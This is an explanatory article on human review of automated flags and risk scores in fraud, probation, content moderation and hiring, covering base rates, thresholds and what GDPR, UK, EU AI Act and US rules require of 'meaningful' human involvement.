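# Human review of automated flags and risk scores in high-stakes decisions

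## What automated systems hand to a reviewer

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks a result that software has produced about someone, before or after an organisation acts on it. Banks use software to pick out suspicious payments, and insurers use it to sort claims. Probation services use it to estimate who is likely to offend again. Welfare and immigration agencies use it to choose which applications to examine more closely, and online platforms use it to scan posts for threats and abuse. The law requires human review for some decisions, and some organisations would want it anyway. The person who checks is the reviewer, and whatever the system passes to that person is its output.

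An automated system usually gives a reviewer a flag, a risk score or a classification. A flag singles out a person, a payment or a post for attention. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely an outcome is, based on how similar past cases ended. A classification puts the case in a category, such as "threat" or "spam". These forms overlap because a system very often assigns a flag or a category when a score crosses a threshold, and the reviewer may never see the score.

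### How the outputs come about

A fraud alert at a bank is a typical flag. A customer who mostly buys groceries and train tickets sends £2,000 to a new payee at three in the morning, from an unfamiliar phone. The bank's system compares the amount, hour, device and payee with the customer's habits and with earlier payments that turned out to be fraudulent. Some systems apply fixed rules, such as holding any first payment above a certain sum. Others use a statistical model to combine the details into one number. Either way, the system holds the payment and adds an alert to an analyst's queue, perhaps with a short reason.

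A reoffending score is built from the records of past offenders whose later offending is known. The probation service in England and Wales has long used the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, now called the All Reoffending Predictor (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*). Analysts built its third version using data on offenders from the first three months of 2002 (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Revalidation*). Staff enter the person's gender, the type of offence, the number of previous sanctions, and the ages at first sanction and current conviction. The calculator then returns the percentage chance of "any proven reoffending" within one year and within two (Statewatch, *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*).

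A two-year figure of 60%, for example, means that about 60 out of 100 people with similar records went on to a new conviction or caution within two years. It doesn't show whether this person will. This version of the scale also leaves out housing, work and drinking, so a man who has found a job and given up alcohol gets the same score as a man with an identical record who has done neither.

How far a reviewer can trust the 60% depends on how closely the old cases match the new ones. Craik and colleagues, who work for the Ministry of Justice, checked the scale against 81,258 people who entered community supervision in the second half of 2018, and it was fairly accurate. The predicted rate of reoffending was 3.82 percentage points too high overall. A randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by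 chance. The scale was less accurate for the whole probation caseload, which included people who had already spent months in the community without a new offence. There it over-predicted reoffending by 17.11 percentage points in the high-risk band. It makes no allowance for offence-free time, so a score that is roughly right on the day of sentence can be much too high a year later for someone who has not reoffended.

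Developers of threat classifiers seldom know what a post's author did next, so they ask people what they see in sample comments and fit a model that predicts those answers for new text. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists "threat" among the attributes scored by Perspective API, a widely used service from the Google unit. The API's documentation, quoted in a GitHub thread, defines the score as the probability, between 0 and 1, that a reader would perceive the attribute in the comment. *Toxicity Score Examples*, from the vendor Protecto, uses a different scorer and lists "If you make this mistake again, I will kill you" with a threat score of 0.81. That sentence might come from a furious stranger or from a friend complaining about a missed penalty.

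Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but other classifiers do similar work with different categories. The "Violent" category in Google Cloud's *Moderate text* covers descriptions of violence and gore, so a war report could well fall into the same category as a threat.

### The threshold

A score leads to action only when someone has chosen a threshold, the value at which the system flags a case or recommends a step. The comment platform Coral, for example, stores the Perspective score so that software can compare it with a defined threshold, according to Coral's *CommentRevisionPerspectiveMetadata*. If a site using Protecto's scorer sets its threshold at 0.80, the sentence about the mistake goes to a moderator, but at 0.85 it appears on the page. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives, the real threats that the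 system lets through, but increases false positives, the harmless posts that it flags. The data cannot settle where to set the threshold, because that is a policy choice about which error is worse.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use when deciding whether to release someone before trial, reduces nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges and earlier convictions, to two scores and a flag. Its developers drew on 750,000 past cases, according to Good Morning America. The tool gives points for each factor and converts the points for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest into two scores from 1 to 6. It also converts the points for the risk of a new violent arrest into a scaled score, but then reduces that score to a "violence flag" that is either present or absent, according to *How the PSA Works* from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research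 (APPR), which supports the tool's users. A judge therefore cannot tell from the flag whether a case is just over the threshold or far above it. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) partly makes up for this by requiring every report to show the person's result on all nine factors.

Each locality then writes its own table matching scores to conditions of release. Fresno County's *Public Safety Assessment* gives an example in which scores of 1 for missing court and 2 for a new arrest lead to release on recognizance (a promise to appear), while scores of 5 and 6 lead to supervision by pretrial services. The county also prints success rates of 89% and 85% beside the two low scores. This is probably more honest than printing the scores alone, since a "1" doesn't show how often people with that score miss court.

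Since 1 October 2026, the probation service in England and Wales has tied the level of supervision more explicitly to assessed risk, need and likelihood of reoffending, as announced in *Implementation of the Sentencing Act 2026 and associated changes to probation practice* (Thornden-Edwards, 2026). In March, Clinks' *Probation reforms* reported that the plan had seven tiers, each with a maximum number of contacts, and added a practitioner's assessment of serious harm to the statistical one. A difference of a few points in score could change how often someone near the edge of a tier sees a probation officer.

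### The recorded label and the question to decide

Developers train a system on what an organisation has recorded, which usually differs from what the reviewer has to decide. Reoffending tools are the clearest case. Craik and colleagues counted only proven reoffences, so their figures leave out crimes that nobody reported or proved. The PSA uses arrests, which need not end in a conviction. Such records can understate or overstate risk. A person whose offences go undetected looks safer than he is, while people from heavily policed communities may "appear 'higher risk'" because police stop and charge them more often, according to a critic quoted by Computer Weekly.

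Other systems also give reviewers an output that doesn't answer the question they have to decide. If an insurer trains a model on past denials, the model predicts which claims its handlers would have refused, including those they would have refused wrongly, but the reviewer has to decide whether the policy covers the loss. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax-office income data with the income that welfare recipients had reported. A discrepancy often led to a debt notice, although it was only a reason to inquire and didn't establish that the recipient owed money. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), recounts the case.

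The gap is wider still for threats, because the label records a reader's impression, while the police officer or moderator wants to know what the writer intends. Readers also disagree about the impression. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that 85% of comments drew some form of disagreement, and that people who all found a comment toxic could still differ over whether it was a threat or an insult. Some evidence also suggests that hostile wording is a poor guide to action. *Perseus's Shield* (Hurt, 2025) examined 14 real threat texts and found heightened hostility among the writers who did not go on to violence. Fourteen texts are too few to support a general rule, but they give a reviewer good reason not to read a high threat score as a measure of danger.

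### Base rates and precision

Even a system with an accurate label and a sensible threshold can produce flags that are mostly wrong. Whether it does depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the condition it is meant to detect is present.

If a welfare agency screens 1,000,000 people and 1 in 1,000 has committed fraud, there are 1,000 fraudsters and 999,000 others. An automated system that catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so reviewers receive 10,890 flags. The share of flags that are correct, called the system's precision, is 900 divided by 10,890, or about 8%, so a reviewer who agreed with every flag would be wrong about 92% of the time.

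The same system does far better where fraud is common. If 1 person in 20 has committed it, the figures change as follows.

| | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| People who committed fraud | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 45,000 |
| Fraudsters missed (false negatives) | 100 | 5,000 |
| Wrong flags (false positives) | 9,990 | 9,500 |
| All flags | 10,890 | 54,500 |
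| Precision | about 8% | about 83% |

If b is the base rate, c the share of true cases that the system catches and w the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, then precision = bc / (bc + (1 − b)w). When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so catching more fraudsters hardly raises precision. If 1 in 1,000 people commit fraud and the system wrongly flags 1% of honest people, its precision would be only 9% even if it caught every fraudster. For half the flags to be correct with a system that catches 90% of fraudsters, the agency would have to cut wrong flags to about 0.09% of honest people.

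A reviewer therefore learns little from a vendor's claim of "99% accuracy". The system in the example is right about 99% of the time across the million people, but a system that never flagged anyone would be right 99.9% of the time. The flag is still useful despite its low precision, because about one in 12 flagged people is a fraudster, compared with one in 1,000 people overall. That is a good reason to open a file, but not to stop someone's benefits.

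Criminal justice data show the same effect. Of the people Craik and colleagues followed, 45.07% had some proven reoffence within two years, but only 2.13% had a serious one. Among men with a history of sexual offending, 8.33% of those in the "very high" band for contact sexual offences had a proven reoffence of that kind, against 0.80% in the low band. The bands do separate higher risk from lower, by a factor of about ten, but roughly eleven in twelve of the "very high" men had no such reoffence on record in the period. Similarly, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), an older American analysis of a commercial risk tool, reported that the tool's predictions of reoffending were correct 61% of the time, but its predictions of violent reoffending were correct only 20% of the time. The rarity of violent offences probably explains a good part of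 that difference.

An 8% chance of a grave crime may still justify closer supervision, but it would be much harder to defend as grounds for years in custody. The reviewer needs to know both the flag's precision and the proposed action before the flag is of much use.

### When a person can check

An organisation can have a reviewer check each case before the decision is made, after it is made, or only as part of a sample. Each kind of review corrects different mistakes.

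Only review before the decision takes effect can spare the person the harm altogether, and the EDPS considers it potentially the most consequential kind. In the fraud example, a perfect reviewer at this stage would clear all 9,990 honest people but would not catch the 100 missed fraudsters, because their files never reach review. A reviewer working case by case would also struggle to notice that the threshold is too low, or that one neighbourhood supplies most of the false positives. The review has to come before any action that affects the person. If police search a man because of a match and let him go once an officer looks at it properly, he has already been searched.

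Automation bias also causes much of its harm at this stage. It is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites drivers who followed their GPS into rivers. A fraud analyst who treats every unflagged account as clean is making the same kind of mistake.

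Review on appeal comes after the decision has taken effect, for example when payments have stopped or a post has been removed. It can reverse the decision and sometimes compensate the person, but they may already have gone weeks without the money or the post. Its great advantage is that the affected person can supply facts the system never had, such as a payslip or the joke that a post was answering. But it reaches only people who know about the decision and have the means to contest it, and it catches almost no false negatives, because someone whose fraud went undetected has no reason to appeal.

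An audit takes a sample of past cases and checks how they turned out. If the sample includes unflagged cases, the audit can find false negatives and reveal a bad threshold or a score that no longer matches actual outcomes. Finding false negatives takes a lot of work when base rates are low. In the fraud example, the 100 missed fraudsters are among 989,110 unflagged people, so auditors would have to examine nearly 10,000 files to expect to find one. Audits can also be slow. The reoffending study followed people who started supervision in 2018, allowed time for the courts to convict them, and came out in 2024. It found that the predictor for contact sexual offences seriously underestimated the actual rate, and the Ministry of Justice later confirmed in a freedom-of-information reply that it had updated the sexual reoffending predictor as a result. Such an update corrects only later scores,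 so somebody has to reopen the files of the men whom staff had already assessed with the old version.

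## What the law requires of the person who reviews

In European and British data protection law, human review mainly determines whether the special rules on automated decisions apply. They apply to important decisions about someone in which no person had a real part, and they usually require the organisation to let the affected person ask for a human to look again. Organisations therefore have a good reason to claim that somebody reviewed the case, and many disputes are about whether the reviewer had a real part in the decision.

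### Article 22 and its British replacement

The EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions.

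Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive sets a separate rule for police and prosecutors. Member states must prohibit solely automated decisions that damage a person's legal position or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

The word "meaningful" comes from guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities and appears in neither article. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the guidelines in its consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Under them, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and the oversight must be more than "a token gesture".

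The UK has since put the word "meaningful" into statute. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone or predict what they will do.

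The same reform loosened the limits on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and notes that the new rules don't apply to earlier decisions. A British lender can now let software refuse a loan without fitting the refusal into one of the old exceptions. The lender must tell the applicant about the decision and provide ways to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data or rely on "recognised legitimate interests", which are purposes the law approves in advance as being in the public interest.

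Many of the outputs described in the previous section can lead to decisions of this kind. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of the draft guidance that the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued on 31 March 2026, gives the example of an automatic freeze on a bank account over suspected fraud. Refusing a benefit or a visa also qualifies because it has a legal effect. But a system that only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as declining a type of payment card, makes no decision of its own. The rules therefore probably cover a bank that freezes accounts based on a model's fraud score, but might not cover one that holds every first payment above a fixed sum.

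The Act sets different tests for the police and the intelligence services. For the police, the rules cover only decisions with adverse effects. A force may also leave out the usual safeguards where, for example, they would prejudice an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker, because their decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore probably fall outside the rule if an officer could have stepped in, even if that officer never opened the file. An employer or a bank could not rely on such an officer under Article 22A.

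### The five criteria in the British guidance

The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, so organisations have to look to the ICO's draft. The draft lists five criteria, covering timing, influence, authority, training and attention to the relevant data, and states that the list isn't exhaustive.

The review must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. Building the system doesn't count as review, because the builders finish their work before anyone's case arrives. Entering the data for the software to assess doesn't count either. A careful review on appeal may be useful to the person, but it comes too late to make the original decision a human one.

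The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, is stricter about reviewers who come in only at the end. For example, if an algorithm has already labelled a pupil a "slacker", it has more or less made the decision, and the teacher is only checking it. A teacher who receives several pieces of information about the pupil and draws her own conclusion has a larger part in the decision. The regulator accepts that a thorough analysis of a finished output can still be meaningful. Otherwise, most fraud and risk scoring would be unlawful even with human review.

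The ICO lists the ability to influence the outcome separately from the discretion and authority to alter it. The two overlap, but a junior analyst whose manager usually takes her advice has influence without authority. A reviewer can also have authority on paper and be unable to use it. In one of the Dutch examples, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to change the record. In another, a firm that assesses claims for insurers tells its staff not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often, so they know they cannot approve every claim that deserves it, even though they can approve any single one.

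Reviewers also need enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, suggests that organisations ask whether reviewers know basic statistics and could make the decision without the algorithm. A reviewer who didn't know that most of the fraud flags in the previous section were wrong would hardly understand that system's limitations. The regulator proposes using a team when one person cannot master both the subject and the software, as may happen in medicine.

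The ICO's last criterion is that the reviewer considers the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based. The Dutch document goes further, because a reviewer often needs facts that the algorithm never had. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary sum look like fraud, and an address field may be blank because the person lives at a protected address. If reviewers are not free to judge whether such facts matter, the decision might still count as solely automated.

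In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful human involvement, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker for repeated lateness, and the HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. In a similar case in the Dutch document, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment. A manager who looked only at the clocking-in data would confirm that he was late but not learn why. The ICO's example would be more convincing if the manager had asked the worker about the lateness.

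The ICO expects reviewers to apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Ad hoc spot-checking "isn't sufficient", because it leaves some decisions with no human involvement. If an agency's software refuses 10,000 applications and staff examine 500 of them, the other 9,500 are still solely automated, even if the staff find no mistakes. The ICO also says organisations should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

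The ICO had not published a final version by mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the regulator had indicated that it would publish the final text over the summer, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO later changed the date to winter 2026 in its list of guidance in development, and it still described its work on automated decisions as forthcoming in a report on online advertising dated 13 November (ICO, 2026). A statutory code of practice is due to follow, but Arnold & Porter don't expect it to take effect until 2027. For now the five criteria are good evidence of how the regulator reads the Act, though a court could read it differently.

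### The red, amber and green candidates

The ICO applied the same test to recruitment in a report on how employers use automated hiring tools. The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* contains a case study of a tool that asks candidates questions and gives each candidate an overall score of red, amber or green. The recruiting manager can see every score and every answer, and she is trained to review them all. In practice she prioritises the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

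The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, so they are solely automated decisions. This is a demanding reading of the law, because she seems to meet most of the criteria. She acts before the rejection takes effect, she has been through the training, and nothing in the case study suggests that she lacked the authority to put a red candidate through. The rejections fail the test because she didn't consider the candidates' answers, which she could have opened at any time.

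Two candidates in the same recruitment round can therefore have different legal positions. The decision on the green candidate counts as human and the decision on the red candidate as automated, although the same manager clicked the button for both. The ICO accepts human involvement as meaningful in a contrasting example, where a recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, weighs the tool's ranking against other material such as CVs, and then decides on each candidate.

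The case study reflects what the ICO found among real employers. Most believed that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to review the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand. But they couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications, and the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. A vendor's survey is fairly weak evidence by itself, but this one is consistent with the ICO's findings. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

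An employer in this position can either change its process so that somebody properly considers every candidate, or accept that software is rejecting candidates and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. For a company with thousands of applicants and two recruiters, the second option may well be more honest.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, thinks the British approach is too narrow. In its response to the consultation, EPIC (2026) warned of a "massive loophole" in which a person presses a button while the system makes all the meaningful decisions. This is probably too pessimistic about the law, since the ICO treated the red candidates as covered by the rules even though they were rejected at the click of a button. The objection is stronger as a point about enforcement, because a rejected candidate cannot tell whether the reviewer read carefully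 or only glanced, and the employer holds nearly all the evidence.

### The Uber cases

Courts have also examined claims of human review. Uber removed drivers from its platform for alleged fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review had been little more than symbolic, and treated the dismissals as automated decisions under Article 22. An organisation that relies on human review therefore needs to be able to show what its reviewers did.

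In a later and much larger case, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 on 17 August 2026 over events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while deactivated, and the regulator found that Uber had not told them enough about the automated decisions.

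The suspected fraud included drivers taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares and accepting trips they didn't intend to complete, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. A detour caused by a closed road or a passenger's change of plan could presumably look much the same, and the driver could have explained it if anyone had asked.

The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, brought through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association. The French regulator received the collective complaint in 2020, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority took the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

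Uber disputes an important part of these findings. It says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it didn't make them permanent without human review. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The regulator calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, which helps explain why it is so large relative to the number of drivers. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports Uber saying that the fraud suspension process ended in 2021 and deactivations based on ratings ended in 2022. Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment.

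The appeal may settle the factual question of whether software or a person made the permanent deactivations. Uber's answer on the temporary suspensions looks weaker. A person who reviews the case only before permanent deactivation took no part in the earlier suspension, and by then the driver has already lost work. Uber would have to argue that a short suspension doesn't affect a driver significantly. Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, took the opposite view, saying that drivers lost their income "from one moment to the next".

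### When the score is already the decision

In the recruitment and Uber cases, one company both ran the software and acted on the output, but often one company produces a score and another uses it. The EU Court of Justice considered that arrangement in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

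The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. In the case before it, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The court was also concerned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

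An organisation that buys in scores therefore can't assume that Article 22 doesn't apply just because a person makes the final decision. If an insurer's claims handlers refuse nearly every claim that an outside company scores as fraudulent, the scoring company may itself be making decisions covered by Article 22. The court gave no figure for "strongly", so it is hard to say how often the handlers would have to disagree with the scores to avoid this. The ruling came after Brexit, so it doesn't bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

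The court had been more specific about the reviewer's work in a June 2022 ruling on airline passenger data (C-817/19). An EU directive requires national units to compare passengers' booking details with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Before a unit passes a match to the police or another authority, somebody must review it individually "by non-automated means".

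The court held that, to make that review effective, a unit must give its staff clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for checking whether a match is correct and whether it is discriminatory. The unit must also document the processing so that others can verify that it was lawful. Where the reviewer and the system disagree, the authorities should give preference to the reviewer's result. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement, partly because nobody can properly review a match without understanding why the system produced it.

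Figures in the judgment show how necessary this review was. In 2018 and 2019, individual review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated comparison were wrong matches. The comparison's precision was therefore about 17% at best.

### The AI Act and the two-person check

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build high-risk systems and how organisations staff them, whether or not the resulting decisions are solely automated. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight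 to competent, trained people with sufficient authority.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calls this a "capability standard" and argues that regulators will struggle to verify it. They can see that a company appointed and trained a reviewer, but not whether that person would notice a wrong output and reject it. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems address part of this problem. According to Bauer, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a reviewer who cannot overturn its output.

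Being able to override a score is different from considering the case. The manager with the red candidates could have overridden every score, and her employer might well have satisfied Article 14 of the AI Act while still making solely automated rejections under data protection law. Complying with the AI Act therefore doesn't settle whether a decision is solely automated under Article 22.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a watchlist, Article 14 also prohibits anyone from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A colleague who just countersigns the first person's conclusion has not verified the match. EU or national law can lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate.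 A wrong match is likely to do the most damage in those fields, so the exception could remove much of the rule's value.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as employment, credit, education and the administration of justice. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027. Until then, a job applicant or borrower in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR. The duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules now start on 2 August 2028.

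### American rules

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, and the rules vary by state and by subject. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, covers health insurance. Before an insurer denies a claim on grounds of medical necessity, its medical director must review the denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The law is unusually clear about who the reviewer must be, and it requires this review only for denials, where mistakes hurt patients most. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study, by contrast, gave the least attention to the people she was turning away.

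In October 2025 California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Legislators took up AI-only firing again in 2026. The state's privacy regulations also define human involvement, and businesses must apply that definition from January 2027 when they use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring and firing. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the technology falls outside the rules on automated decisions, much as it would in Britain.

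In the best-known American ruling, the reviewer was a judge. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the trial court had seen a score from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool from the previous section. He argued, among other things, that he couldn't test the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community.

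To enforce those limits, the court required any report containing the score to carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the score rests on data about groups, and that some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. An appeal court can examine that explanation, but it's a fairly weak check, because most criminal cases offer several other reasons for a sentence, and a judge could cite them sincerely without knowing how much the score had affected him.

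### Where "meaningful" remains undefined

The table compares what the main rules require of the review. For Article 22, it includes the EU guidelines because the article itself gives little detail.

| Rule | Timing | Authority | Information | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with EU guidelines | Before the decision, to keep it outside the article; afterwards, as a safeguard | Enough to change the decision | All relevant data | No record of each review in the article itself |
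| UK Article 22A, with the ICO's draft | Before the decision applies to the person, in every case | Discretion and authority to alter the outcome | The relevant data and factors, plus training on the system | How the person was involved |
| EU passenger-data ruling | Before the unit passes on a match | The reviewer's result takes preference | Objective criteria and an understandable reason for the match | Documentation that allows others to check lawfulness |
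| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While the system is in use; before any action on a biometric match | Power to disregard, override or stop; two people for biometric matches | The system's capacities and limits | Automatic logs, which the user keeps for at least six months |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Before a denial | The medical director's independent judgement | The individual case, beyond any recommendation | None specific to the review |
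| California privacy regulations | Before the decision | Authority to make or change it | The output and other relevant information | None specific to the review |
| *State v. Loomis* | At sentencing | The judge decides; the score cannot be determinative | Written warnings with the score | Reasons that support the sentence independently |

The rules largely agree on the authority a reviewer must have, but they are much vaguer about how thoroughly the reviewer must examine each case. None of them sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or a rate of disagreement with the system below which review stops being credible. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful, and it declined to name an ideal review time because that depends on the context.

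That caution is reasonable, since any fixed number would be wrong for many kinds of work, but it leaves ordinary cases uncertain. Suppose a benefits officer opens every flagged file, spends 40 seconds on it and agrees with the system 99% of the time. If only 8% of the flags are correct, she is plainly not reviewing them. But a careful officer would agree just as often if nearly all the flags were correct, so a regulator would then have to find out what she did in those 40 seconds. In the UK, the government could settle such a case without waiting for a court. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, declaring whether a described kind of involvement is meaningful.

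## Deciding which cases to review, when, and with how many people

How closely a reviewer reads a file depends heavily on decisions managers make before it reaches her. They choose which cases go to a person, whether the organisation acts while a case is awaiting review, and how many people review cases. If they choose badly, even a reviewer with good training and full authority will have little chance to use them.

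### Which cases get a reviewer

Almost no organisation can have a person review every case. In the fraud example, reading all 1,000,000 files at 20 minutes each would take over 333,000 hours. Agencies therefore usually review either every case where they are about to act against someone or only the cases with borderline scores.

Reviewing every adverse decision, as Arizona requires of health insurers for denials on medical grounds, focuses effort where a mistake does most harm to the person being assessed. But a decision in that person's favour can hurt someone else. If a threat classifier fails to flag a real threat, reviewing only adverse decisions will miss the error, and the person threatened may be harmed.

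Reviewing only borderline cases is cheaper than reviewing every case. Many AI tools for insurance claims predict the most likely answer and send uncertain cases to a review queue, according to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the company CureIS Healthcare. This makes sense if most errors are close to the threshold, but bad data can produce a wrong output that looks certain. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for instance, the software sometimes mismatched employers' names and counted the same earnings twice, according to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Counting a whole job twice creates a large discrepancy, so a reviewer who saw only close cases would probably never have seen it.

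The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should pass a case to a person when, for example, income records conflict with what the claimant declared. It also warns that automated systems often can't assess their own limits, so an organisation shouldn't leave the choice of cases entirely to the software.

For high-stakes decisions, it is safer to review every adverse case and sample the rest. Without the sample, nobody will learn what the system misses, but it can't replace the individual reviews, because the ICO doesn't accept ad hoc spot checks as human involvement. A purely random sample is inefficient because auditors in the fraud example would open nearly 10,000 files for each missed fraudster they found. If half of the 100 missed fraudsters were among the 20,000 people who scored just below the threshold, auditors would find about one for every 400 files they opened in that group. They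 still need some random files, because people committing a kind of fraud that the system doesn't recognise will have low scores.

Finding no missed fraud in a random sample is also limited evidence that the system misses few people. If the system were missing 1 person in 1,000, auditors who opened 3,000 random files would still have about a 5% chance of finding nobody (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). Their review would take 1,000 hours, and finding nobody would only make a miss rate above 1 in 1,000 unlikely. In this agency, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean nearly 1,000 missed fraudsters, more than the system catches.

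### Acting before the review

Whether to act on a flag before review depends mainly on which mistake the organisation can undo. A payment to a fraudster may be gone within minutes, so a bank has good reason to hold it immediately. A welfare agency can often recover an overpayment later, but a family whose benefits stop still needs to buy food this week, so the agency should normally keep paying until a reviewer has decided.

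Acting first also makes the interim measure itself an automated decision, as the Dutch regulator held of Uber's temporary suspensions.

An interim measure should restrict only what is under suspicion. For the customer who sent £2,000 at three in the morning, the bank can hold that payment without blocking the customer's card, rent or wages. Freezing the whole account is easier to justify if someone else seems to have taken it over, but the bank should still be able to release money for essentials.

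The measure should also expire automatically. If a hold ends after, say, 24 hours unless a reviewer has examined the case and renewed it, a backlog costs the bank money and gives it a reason to hire more reviewers. Without a time limit, the backlog harms the customer instead. Automatic expiry will let some fraud through in busy weeks, so a bank might reasonably set a longer limit for large payments, but it should choose that limit before the queue builds up.

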